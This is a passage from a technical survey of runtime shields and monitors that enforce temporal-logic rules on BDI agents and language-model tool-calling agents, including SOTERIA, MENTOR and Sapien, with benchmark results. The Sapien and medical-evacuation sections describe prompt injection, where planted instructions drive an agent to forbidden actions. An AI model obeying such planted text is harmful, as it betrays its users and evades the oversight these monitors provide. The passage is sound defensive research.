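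Zaman and Neary also compared seven compilers on ordinary planning problems without streams. They ran six tasks with PDDL3 constraints, each with five different numbers of constraints, up to 128, and allowed 180 seconds and 3 gigabytes per run. SAM-TD, TCORE, Plan4Past and Baier and McIlraith's compiler solved all 30 problems, LCC and LiftedTCORE solved 22 each, and Torres and Baier's compiler solved 15. In the two storage tasks, LCC and LiftedTCORE succeeded with one constraint but ran out of memory at the next number tested. On the 11 problems that all seven compilers solved, LCC was the fastest with a geometric mean of 1.15 seconds, ahead of SAM-TD with 1.88 and Plan4Past with 2.47, although each time comes from a single run.

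## Shields on agents that run ready-made plans, 2022 to 2025

Every compiler described so far hands its output to a planner, which searches for a strategy. Many agents do no such search. A programmer writes their plans in advance, and the agent chooses among them as events occur. A popular design of this kind is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which has four components:

- *Beliefs* are the facts that the agent currently accepts about itself, its environment and other agents. They can be wrong.
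- *Goals* are what the agent is trying to achieve.
- *Plans* are recipes. Each has a triggering event (usually a new goal), a context condition that the agent's beliefs must satisfy, and a list of steps. A step can be an action, a change of belief or a subgoal, which triggers another plan.
- *Intentions* are plans that the agent has started and not yet finished. An intention is a stack, in which each plan serves a subgoal of the plan below it.

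Anand Rao published AgentSpeak(L), a language for agents that run ready-made plans, in 1996. An agent written in it repeats a fixed cycle. It takes an event, collects the plans that the event triggers, discards those whose context condition is false, and picks one of the rest, usually the first. It adds this plan to an intention and then executes a step of one of its intentions. Programs in such languages seldom specify the effects of actions, so the agent usually cannot predict a plan's outcome.

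### A formula attached to a plan

In *Safety Shields, an Automated Failure Handling Mechanism for BDI Agents* (2022), Ferrando and Cardoso proposed attaching shields to individual plans. They gave the full rules in *Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement* (2023). The programmer writes an LTL formula above a plan, and the shield enforces it from when the agent selects the plan until the plan ends, including during subplans. A context condition is weaker because the agent checks it only before the plan starts and it can refer only to beliefs.

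The traces of these shields consist of events instead of states. The event +b means that the agent adds the belief b, −b that it removes b, and +!g that it adopts the goal g. Before each step, the shield appends the proposed event to the recorded trace and checks whether the result violates the formula. The trace is empty when the plan starts, so if a programmer attached the valve rule to a plan for opening the valve, the shield would have no record of a test that passed during an earlier plan.

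The 2023 paper's main example is a rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste at waypoints 1 and 3. It starts at waypoint 1 and has two plans. The first goes through waypoint 2 and requires the rover to believe that a fast inspection is wanted, which it does at the start. The second goes through waypoint 4 and has no condition. At each new waypoint, the rover measures the radiation and stores the reading as a belief. The shield requires every reading to be low. Ferrando and Cardoso write this as "always +rad(low)". Taken literally, that would require every event, even the rover's movements, to be a low reading. "Never +rad(high)" is closer to the rule they describe.

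If the radiation at waypoint 2 is high, the example runs as follows:

1. The rover receives the goal of inspecting the plant. Both plans are possible, so the agent picks the first, and the shield starts with an empty trace.
2. The first step is a subgoal, inspecting waypoint 1. The agent puts the plan for it on top of the intention, the rover inspects the barrel, and the agent removes the finished subplan.
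3. The rover moves to waypoint 2. The move itself violates nothing, so the shield allows it. The sensor then reports high radiation.
4. The agent is about to add the belief that the radiation is high. This event would violate the formula, so the shield stops the step and the plan fails.
5. The agent undoes what it did under the plan, in reverse order. Only the move needs undoing, so the rover drives back to waypoint 1.
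6. The agent adopts the goal again. It has a record of having tried the first plan, so it picks the second. It inspects waypoint 1 again and continues through waypoint 4.

The shield reacts in step 4, when the rover is already at waypoint 2, so it only stops the rover from continuing on that route and does not keep it out of the radiation. The regression encoding would block the move in advance if the planning domain listed high radiation as a possible outcome. A BDI shield has no list of outcomes, so before the agent acts, it can check the action but not its result.

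A programmer can get the same behaviour without a shield by adding a check before every step of every plan. Ferrando and Cardoso automate this with a script that inserts the checks, so changing the rule only requires changing the formula. Their prototype runs on JaCaMo, a platform for systems of several agents, and the script processed about 1,000 plans in less than half a second. At run time, the overhead was noticeable but grew linearly with the number of steps in a plan. Nested plans were the worst case, because a step in a subplan has to pass the shields of its own plan and of every plan that contains it. Ten shielded plans of 50 steps each need 500 checks if they run side by side, but 50 · (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 2,750 if each is a subplan of the one before. These tests used placeholder actions and did not measure how often a second plan succeeds where the first has failed.

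### No guarantee of another plan

The agent can go back and try another plan only if it can undo the actions it has already taken. The programmer has to supply a list of opposite actions, and some actions have no opposite. Ferrando and Cardoso acknowledge that this may leave fewer ways to reach the goal, or none. When the agent has no plans left to try, the goal fails, and the agent runs a failure plan if the programmer has written one.

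The robot at the one-way door shows how this can happen. Suppose a programmer gives it two plans for reaching the laboratory, in this order: "pass-door, enter-lab" and "scan, pass-door, enter-lab". The robot picks the first, and in the corridor the shield blocks enter-lab because the robot has not scanned its badge. The robot cannot go back through the door, and the second plan starts with a scan, which is possible only in the lobby. It is stuck, although its library contains a plan that would have worked. Listing the plans in the other order would have avoided the problem, but the method does not check the order. A solution to the compiled problem, by contrast, is proved to reach the goal as well as obey the shield.

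Some BDI programs allow a stronger guarantee. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a tool that exhaustively checks programs in the agent language Gwendolen before they run. The tool can check, for example, whether the agent will eventually believe that it has reached its destination. A shield cannot guarantee a goal property like this one. However, the property concerns only the agent's belief, so a faulty position sensor could make it true when the agent is somewhere else. Ferrando and Cardoso chose to check at run time because exhaustive checking becomes intractable as agents grow more complex.

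### Suspending a plan instead of abandoning it

If the cause of a violation is temporary, the agent may only need to wait. In *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields* (2025), Ferrando and Cardoso therefore suspend the intention and resume it later. They also let each shield record events from the agent's other intentions and from other agents. However, the new shields check only beliefs and goals, because undoing an action depends too much on the domain.

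Their first example is the rule "whenever b is added, c must be added next". As a past formula this is Y(+b) → +c, meaning that if the previous event added b, the current one adds c. The agent's plan adds b and then adopts the goal g, while c has to come from outside:

| Event | Source | Y(+b) → +c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +!t | triggers the plan | T | recorded |
| +b | plan | T | recorded |
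| +!g | plan | **F** | blocked, intention suspended |
| +c | outside | T | recorded |
| +!g | plan, second attempt | T | recorded, intention resumed |

The rule for resuming requires the recorded trace to comply with the formula again. This is puzzling, because once a trace violates a safety property, no continuation can satisfy it. Ferrando and Cardoso themselves pointed out in 2022 that a monitor for such a property can only report "violated" or "inconclusive".

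In this example, the recorded trace never violates anything, because the shield blocks +!g before recording it. The trace is still +!t, +b, which the next event can continue legally. Read literally, the condition for resuming is therefore true from the moment the agent suspends the intention. It is more useful to check whether the recorded trace *followed by the waiting event* would comply, which is true only after +c. The prototype similarly checks the blocked step again before carrying it out. This check works only if the monitor does not keep the rejected event in its trace.

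Waiting helps only if c is the next event. If another agent adds d first, the trace becomes +!t, +b, +d, and no later event can repair it. The shield could block the agent's own goal but not an event from outside, and Schneider's halting monitors have the same limit.

### Recovering from an outside event

For violations that come from outside, Ferrando and Cardoso introduce *recovery shields*, which specify when a suspended intention may resume. The agent generates this condition automatically by finding the first event at which the recorded trace violates the formula, then requiring the opposite of that event and of every event after it. The opposite of adding a belief is removing it, and that of adopting a goal is dropping it.

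Suppose the rule is "whenever b is added, the agent must adopt the goal g next". The plan adds b, but before it can adopt g, other agents add c and remove d. The trace is

+!t, +b, +c, −d.

The first violation is +c, because +!g should have come at that point. The recovery condition therefore requires −c and +d. When both have occurred, the intention resumes and the agent adopts g. The removal of d did not contribute to the violation, but the intention still has to wait for d to be added back. Ferrando and Cardoso concede that the condition may include unnecessary requirements and that a suitable condition may not exist.

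The complete trace is now

+!t, +b, +c, −d, −c, +d, +!g,

in which b is still followed by c. The agent adds the events from the suspension to the shield's old trace, so that the shield can detect any new violation, but this also preserves the old one. If one applies the published rules literally, the shield rejects +!g again. The agent then generates a second recovery condition, which requires the opposites of all four outside events, including the two that were meant to repair the first violation. Ferrando and Cardoso claim that meeting the recovery condition restores compliance, and omit the proof for lack of space. For a safety property evaluated on the whole trace, this claim cannot be true.

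The condition does restore the beliefs the agent held before the interruption, since c is removed and d is added back. "Compliant again" makes sense if events that cancel each other out are ignored, which leaves +!t, +b, +!g. But other agents may have acted on c before it was removed, and the shortened trace would not show this.

The case study has the same difficulty. An assistant agent books a dentist appointment for 15:00 under the shield "never +blocked(15)". During the booking, the user tells the agent that 15:00 is no longer free, and the agent suspends the intention. The recovery condition is −blocked(15), so the agent resumes and completes the booking when the user's other engagement falls through. But the trace still contains +blocked(15), so the shield's formula is still false.

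A different formula avoids the problem. Let `step` be true when the assistant takes a step of its plan, `blocked` when someone blocks the time, and `freed` when someone frees it. The shield

step → ¬(¬freed S blocked)

allows the assistant to take a step only if nobody has blocked the time since it was last free. Outside events can never violate this formula, because it restricts only the assistant's own steps. The shield holds those steps back while the time is blocked and allows them once it is free, so a separate recovery condition is unnecessary.

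Neither formula would recall a message the assistant has already sent. In the published program, the assistant first sends the request to the dentist, and the user blocks the time one second later. The dentist has therefore probably received the request before the suspension, which delays only the assistant's remaining steps.

Ferrando and Cardoso implemented the recovery shields in JaCaMo but report no timings. They assume the agent observes every event relevant to its shields. If nobody frees the time, the intention stays suspended and the assistant never books the appointment.

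### Monitors built from planning models

BDI shields need no model of the world, but a planner's strategy depends on the accuracy of its model. *RVPLAN* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2022) generates monitors that check a planner's assumptions while an agent carries out a plan. It turns preconditions into past formulas, the reverse of what the regression encoding does.

The example is a rover on a three-by-three grid that has to inspect two tanks and avoid radiation. The first action of its plan moves it right, from the corner cell to the next one. The move has four preconditions: the rover is in the corner, a path leads from the corner to the next cell, that cell is empty, and it has no radiation. At run time, the monitor receives observations instead of complete states. For each fact p, the event p⁺ means that the rover has observed p to be true, and p⁻ that it has observed p to be false. The monitor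 checks

H(right → Y((¬at⁻ S at⁺) ∧ (¬path⁻ S path⁺) ∧ (¬empty⁻ S empty⁺) ∧ (¬rad⁺ S rad⁻))).

Each *since* formula in it means that the most recent observation of the fact matched the precondition. If someone puts a crate in the next cell after the planner has finished, and the rover then looks at the cell, it observes empty⁻. The third *since* formula becomes false, so the monitor reports a violation when the rover is about to move. If the rover has not looked at the cell since the crate arrived, the last observation is still empty⁺ and the monitor reports nothing. The formula also requires at least one observation of each fact, so the monitor has to receive the initial state as a series of observations.

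Ferrando and Cardoso compared two ways of generating formulas for a monitor. The first generates a formula for each action in a particular plan, and the second generates a formula with variables for each general action in the domain. Both took less than a tenth of a second to generate the formulas. The first produced a running monitor faster for plans of up to about 70 actions. For longer plans the second was faster, because its formulas do not depend on the plan, and it also processed events faster. An agent could therefore start with a monitor for its current plan while the general one is still being built.

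RVPLAN does not monitor the effects of actions. Ferrando and Cardoso argue that most effects are preconditions of a later action, so a failure shows up there. In their example, however, no later action requires a tank to have been inspected. If the camera failed during both inspections, the rover would complete its plan without raising an alarm or reaching its goal. *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification* (2022) calls it a "silent mission failure" when a user may believe that a robot has succeeded although its assumptions failed along the way.

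The 2022 tool only detects failures. *Runtime Monitoring of Action Specifications for Replanning in Classical Planning* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2025) adds replanning. When a monitor finds that an action no longer works as the model predicts, for example because of a faulty actuator, the system changes the action's description and then searches for a new plan. If the problem has a shield, the new search must start from the current values of the added fluents, so those values must be kept during replanning, just as they must be kept across a restart.

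## Temporal rules for language-model agents, 2023 to 2026

A belief-desire-intention agent takes its steps from plans that a programmer wrote in advance, whereas in a language-model agent, the model, a program trained to generate text, produces each step as it is needed. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the model outputs a *tool call*, which names a piece of software and the arguments to run it with, such as "cancel reservation RES123". The surrounding program runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again to get the next call.

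The trace that a shield checks is a list of tool calls with their arguments and results. The rules usually come from documents written for people, such as an airline's cancellation policy, so someone has to translate them into formulas. Often no planning domain lists what each tool may do, so a planner has nothing to search.

The rules also have to connect the arguments of different calls. In "Before cancelling a reservation, check that none of its flights has been flown", the check and the cancellation must concern the same reservation. For one reservation *r*, the past form is cancel(*r*) → O checked(*r*), which has the same shape as the valve rule. But the number of reservations has no limit, so a fixed number of bits is not enough, and a monitor must store either one bit for each reservation it has encountered or the list of calls.

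### A safety module for household robots

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) puts an LTL monitor between a language model and a robot. A designer states the constraints in English, GPT-4 translates them into LTL, and an expert checks the formulas. The monitor then turns them into an automaton. When the language model proposes an action, the monitor works out which facts the action would change and allows it only if the automaton could still reach an accepting mode. Otherwise, it blocks the action, adds an explanation to the language model's input and requests another action.

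The module also checks the automaton when the model tries to stop. In one example, the robot had put a book on a shelf, and a constraint required it to visit the television afterwards. The module blocked it from finishing until it had done so. However, the automaton contains only the rules and no map of the house. If a locked door kept the robot from the television, the automaton would still have a path to an accepting mode that the robot could not follow.

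Yang and colleagues tested the module on 20 simulated household tasks with up to five constraints each. One set of constraints concerned only the order of visiting rooms, and the other also covered objects. These are the percentages of runs that completed the task and that broke no constraint:

| | Rooms: completed | Rooms: safe | Objects: completed | Objects: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model not told the constraints | 90 | 38 | 94 | 30 |
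| Constraints in the model's input | 100 | 56 | 100 | 56 |
| Module, unchecked formulas | 76 | 84 | 88 | 94 |
| Module, formulas checked by experts | 98 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

A monitor enforces whatever formulas it has, so the unsafe runs in the third row point to errors in translation. Such errors also lower completion, because a wrong formula can block a harmless step.

By 2025, researchers were applying similar rules to software tools in general. AgentSpec, by Wang and others, checks a condition whenever a certain kind of call occurs. Agent-C, by Kamath and others, supports constraints on the order of calls and on the flow of data between them. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) points out that these systems monitor the agent as it runs, but do not verify a plan beforehand or use one to help the agent after blocking it.

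### Verifying a plan before the first call

SOTERIA has the language model write a complete plan, then checks it against two kinds of specification before any tool runs. A *contract* gives the precondition that a tool's inputs must meet and the *postcondition* that its result will meet. A *policy specification* is a formula about the whole list of calls, such as the rule about flown flights.

The plan is a *guarded transition system*, a graph whose nodes are stages of the task. Each transition makes at most one tool call, and a guard, a condition on the data collected so far, determines whether the plan may take it. He and colleagues give this plan for cancelling a reservation:

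| Stage | Guard | Action | Next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up | none | get the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | none | compute hours since booking | Decide |
| Decide | hours ≤ 24 | none | Cancel |
| Decide | hours > 24 | none | Not permitted |
| Cancel | none | cancel the reservation | Done |

"Done" is an accepting stage, and "Not permitted" is a halting stage, where the agent cannot safely continue. The plan contains a deliberate error, since it never checks whether a flight has been flown.

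For each stage *s*, the verifier computes a condition Σ(*s*) that describes everything the plan's variables could be when it gets there. It works forwards from the start, the opposite direction to regression, adding the guard and the tool's postcondition at every transition. Where several transitions lead to the same stage, it joins their conditions with "or". The program verifier Dafny then checks three properties:

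- *Contracts.* If a transition with guard *g* calls a tool with precondition P, then Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* must imply P for the arguments used.
- *Progress.* Every stage before the end must be reachable, so Σ(*s*) must be satisfiable. If the stage has guards *g*₁, …, *g*ₙ, then Σ(*s*) must imply *g*₁ ∨ … ∨ *g*ₙ, so that the plan never gets stuck. The two guards in the example cover every number of hours.
- *Policy.* The verifier keeps a log of the calls on each path, with their order, arguments and results, and records which results each variable depends on. Every policy formula must be true of the log in every final stage.

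The example fails the policy check because the log on the path to "Done" contains a cancellation but no check for flown flights. This log serves the same purpose as the fluents added in the past-time encoding, but it exists only during verification.

If a check fails, SOTERIA sends the model a diagnosis and asks for a corrected plan, up to eight times in the main experiments. If no version passes every check, the agent continues with the version that came closest to passing. Verified *sub-plans* for standard procedures make planning easier, because a larger plan can call one like a tool and rely only on its contract. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 planning attempts in one airline test produced a verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

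Plans may not contain loops, so they cannot express the strong-cyclic solution to the valve problem, which repeats the test until it passes. Every path through a verified plan ends after finitely many steps, as in a strong solution, but it may end in a halting stage.

### The monitor and the way back to the plan

The model receives the remaining steps of its verified plan as a worklist, which shrinks as results determine whether the guards hold, but it may propose any call, including one outside the plan. Before the tool runs, a monitor appends the proposed call to the recorded trace and evaluates the policy formulas by searching the trace. The one-step rules of past-time logic were designed to avoid this search, but it takes very little time compared with a response from the model.

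Suppose the model tries to cancel RES123 before checking for flown flights. The monitor blocks the call and reports the missing check. The model runs the check, which returns "true", and tries the cancellation again, which the monitor now allows. After each call, the monitor also compares the result with the tool's postcondition. If they disagree, it aborts the task, because the verification relied on a false contract.

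After a step is blocked, the worklist shows which permitted steps lead towards the end of the task. SOTERIA's agent looks for another branch of the same plan, whereas a belief-desire-intention agent falls back on another plan from its library. If the plan has no other branch, the model has to work out how to proceed by itself.

Blocking individual calls cannot enforce rules about what must happen later. For example, one benchmark requires the agent to read back every file it writes, and no single call breaks this rule. SOTERIA therefore verifies that every path to an accepting stage includes this read, and checks again for unmet obligations when the task ends. Its strict mode, for high-stakes work, allows only the calls the plan permits next.

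### What 100 per cent conformance means

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks from three benchmarks: airline reservations, retail orders, and longer jobs with files and documents from a collection called Toolathlon. They compared it with the same four language models without any guardrail and with three other guardrails, including AgentSpec. With SOTERIA, every run conformed to all the specifications. The best result for any alternative, on any benchmark with any model, was 93 per cent. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without a violation. The table gives success rates in per cent, first for the best alternative and then for SOTERIA:

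| Model | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114) | Toolathlon (43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 / 60.0 | 20.2 / 35.1 | 2.3 / 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 / 62.0 | 38.6 / 45.6 | 2.3 / 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 / 70.0 | 31.6 / 56.1 | 4.7 / 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 / 88.0 | 46.5 / 90.4 | 11.6 / 18.6 |

The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. Average success over the twelve combinations rises from 27 to 47 per cent.

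He and colleagues define conformance by the same specifications that the monitor enforces. If the monitor blocks every call that would break a formula, the number of broken formulas must be zero, even for an agent that does nothing. The 100 per cent conformance therefore shows that the monitor works as intended, and that agents met obligations such as reading files back, which blocking alone cannot ensure. It does not show that the formulas match the airline's policy.

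The success rate is more informative, since the benchmarks' own evaluators decide whether the agent completed the task. On the retail tasks, Opus completed 53.5 per cent without a guardrail, counting runs with violations, and 90.4 per cent with SOTERIA. He and colleagues found that the unguarded model often gathered the necessary information and then handed the customer to a human. The plan specified which change to make and when. On Toolathlon, Opus completed more tasks unguarded (30.2 per cent, most of them with violations) than with SOTERIA (18.6 per cent).

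He and colleagues also added SOTERIA's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. Verifying the plan raised conformance from 74 to 80 per cent with GPT-5.4-mini and from 54 to 56 per cent with Gemini, because the model could still depart from its plan. Conformance reached 100 per cent only when they added the monitor. No configuration had the monitor without a plan, so the test does not show how much the plan itself helps an agent to recover. AgentSpec, a monitor without a plan, allows a rough comparison. Over five runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, SOTERIA's average success was 50.8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 46.3 to 55.3) and AgentSpec's was 48.0 per cent (45.5 to 50.5). The intervals overlap, so SOTERIA's advantage in that setting may be small or absent.

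### Checking rules drafted by a machine

SOTERIA's specifications also start as a language model's draft. He et al. then went through each policy clause by clause, corrected the draft and wrote formulas for missing cases. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 98 formulas. When they audited the results, they still found missing rules and formulas that misstated the policy.

The conformance score would not reveal any errors that remain in the formulas. If a formula is too weak, the monitor permits a forbidden call and the scorer counts no violation. If it is too strict, the monitor blocks legitimate calls, and the scorer counts violations by the other systems of a rule that is not in the policy. Finding such errors requires judging the same traces again without the formulas, for example by having people who know the policy review them.

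*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the checking. One language model translates a written manual into formulas, and another generates example traces and labels them as compliant or not. A program evaluates the formulas on the traces and compares the results with the labels. When they differ, the models revise whichever they identify as wrong, and a third model settles disputes. Anand and colleagues say that agreement at the end is evidence of consistency but not proof that the formulas capture the manual. Two models can misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. The method also depends on a strong translation model, and compliance fell with weaker ones.

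### MENTOR: marking unsafe and useful calls

In MENTOR's main example, an agent books business trips under a manual with three rules. It must check the distance before any booking, may not book a flight for a trip of less than 500 km, and may book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available. LTL formulas express the order of the agent's calls, the consequences of their results, and the requirement that the agent complete a booking. Separate constraints cover arguments such as the travel class, and the logic solver Z3 finds permitted values when an argument breaks a constraint.

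MENTOR turns the LTL formulas into a game between the agent and its environment, much as Alshiekh and colleagues did for learning agents. It solves the game once per manual and marks two kinds of call at each of the agent's positions. *Unsafe* calls break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. *Progressing* calls bring the agent closer to fulfilling an open duty. Before the distance check, for instance, both kinds of booking are unsafe and the check is progressing. The agent may make any safe call, but if the call does not help with an open duty, MENTOR reminds the agent of the duty and suggests a progressing call. MENTOR also treats ending the task as a call and blocks it while a duty is open, unless the agent has reached a preset limit on the number of calls.

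The task and some tool results are in ordinary language, so another language model, the *labeller*, converts them into events that the formulas can use. A labelling mistake can cause a wrong decision even if the formulas are correct.

MENTOR can deliver its decisions in two ways. The *prompt shield* returns a blocked call with the relevant rule and a suggestion. The *token shield* is a preemptive shield because it acts while the model is still writing the call, token by token (tokens are small pieces of text). It sets to zero the probability of tokens that can lead only to unsafe tools and raises the probability of those that lead to progressing calls.

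The benchmarks score compliance with their own evaluators rather than MENTOR's formulas, although Anand and colleagues built one of the two main benchmarks themselves. They report the percentage of tasks on which all five of an agent's runs succeed. In four domains of their own benchmark, the prompt shield raised this figure for GPT-5.4 mini from 62 to 77, 49 to 63, 21 to 40 and 34 to 61. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained between 3 and 14 points, and the smallest gain is well within the standard errors of about 6 points. On the other benchmark, the small model Llama 3.1 rose from 0 to 76 on banking tasks and from 0 to 85 on healthcare tasks. These scores count both unfinished tasks and violations as failures, so they are not directly comparable with SOTERIA's conformance.

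### Sapien: a separate policy for every task

MENTOR and SOTERIA prepare rules once for a whole domain. In *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a new policy for each task, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation. The policy is written before the agent reads any web pages or emails, so instructions planted in them, an attack known as *prompt injection*, cannot change it. If the user's request relies on a document for details, such as a to-do list, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent has fetched the document.

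A policy is an extended regular expression, a pattern for sequences of calls. The policy for "pay my Acme invoice" lets the agent read the invoices, then make one payment to Acme for an amount on the list. Sapien turns the pattern into a nondeterministic automaton and stores the results of earlier calls alongside each active mode. It allows a call only if the trace with that call added is a prefix of some sequence that matches the pattern. Anything the policy does not mention is therefore forbidden, whereas SOTERIA and MENTOR forbid only what conflicts with a rule. If code cannot check a condition, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, the policy can include a yes-or-no question for a language model.

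On the 97 short tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer tasks than unrestricted agents, depending on the model. On all 108 Toolathlon tasks, success stayed within 4 per cent of the unrestricted rate. To measure security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent and checked whether the policy would still rule out the attacker's goal. The policy ruled it out in 93 to 95 per cent of 949 cases on AgentDojo and 65 per cent of 212 cases on Toolathlon. With a plain list of allowed tools, the figures were 83 to 87 per cent on AgentDojo and 32 per cent on Toolathlon. Nobody reviews Sapien's policies before use, so its results include the effect of policy errors.

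How well agents recover from a block varies with the task. On Toolathlon, they resolved 84 per cent of blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, they followed only 17 of 54 blocked calls with an allowed one, and failed 11 of the 20 tasks that had a block. Most of those blocks stopped the step that carries out the task itself, such as changing a payment, which had no alternative.

### A shield against injected instructions

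*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) tests a shield on a simulated agent that arranges medical evacuations. The shield's rules cover where aircraft and patient records may go, what must have happened beforehand, and what free text such as a cargo list contains. One past-time rule requires clearance and launch authority within a set period before take-off. The shield applies each proposed call to a copy of the simulated world, checks the rules there, and carries out the call only if it passes.

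A small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, chose the calls in 12 runs under each of four conditions. With injected instructions and no shield, it reached the forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs (95 per cent confidence interval 25.4 to 74.6 per cent). With the shield, it did so in 0 of 12 (0 to 24.2 per cent). If the shield had no effect, all six failures would fall in the same group of 12 only about 1.4 per cent of the time. The shield probably helped, but the data are still compatible with a failure rate above one in five when it is used. Without injected instructions, the model reached the forbidden state once in 12 unshielded runs and never with the shield, which is too small a difference to interpret. Kekatos and colleagues stress that the counts are weak evidence about larger models.

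Kekatos and colleagues also ran 400 episodes with a simple scripted planner that does not know the rules. The shield reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 77 per cent to zero, and deliveries of the patient's record fell from 100 to 85 per cent. After a refusal, the planner tried another hospital or requested the missing authority, and it recovered in 248 of 308 episodes. They report that no permitted hospital was reachable in the other 60, so the shield prevented only deliveries that would have broken a rule.

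### Comparison with compilation

Compilation applies the rules while a planner searches for a strategy. The systems for language models apply their rules later:

| Method | What it checks | What it ensures about the task |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | every strategy the planner could return | the strategy reaches the goal |
| SOTERIA | a plan after the model has written it, then each call | the verified plan ends in success or a safe refusal |
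| MENTOR | each call, using a game solved in advance | the rules leave a compliant ending open, and the agent cannot finish early until it reaches the call limit |
| 2023 safety module | each action, using an automaton | the rules leave a compliant ending open, and the robot cannot stop early |
| Sapien | each call, using a policy for the task | nothing |
| Shield of Kekatos and colleagues | each call, on a copy of the world | nothing |

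Only compilation guarantees that the agent completes the task, provided that its model lists every outcome and the agent observes the whole state. SOTERIA's contracts are a partial model of this kind, but none of its three checks compares the plan with the user's request, which is stated only in ordinary language. A plan could pass all three and still cancel the wrong reservation, if it first makes all the required checks of that reservation.

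Suppose a language model proposes that the robot go through the one-way door without scanning its badge. A check of only the next call would allow this. MENTOR's game contains only the information in the manual, so it would also allow the move unless the manual described the door as one-way. SOTERIA would reject the plan before the robot moved, because entering the laboratory without a scan violates the policy. The model would then have to write a better plan within its limited number of attempts. A planner that searches the compiled problem exhaustively would find a safe plan whenever one exists.
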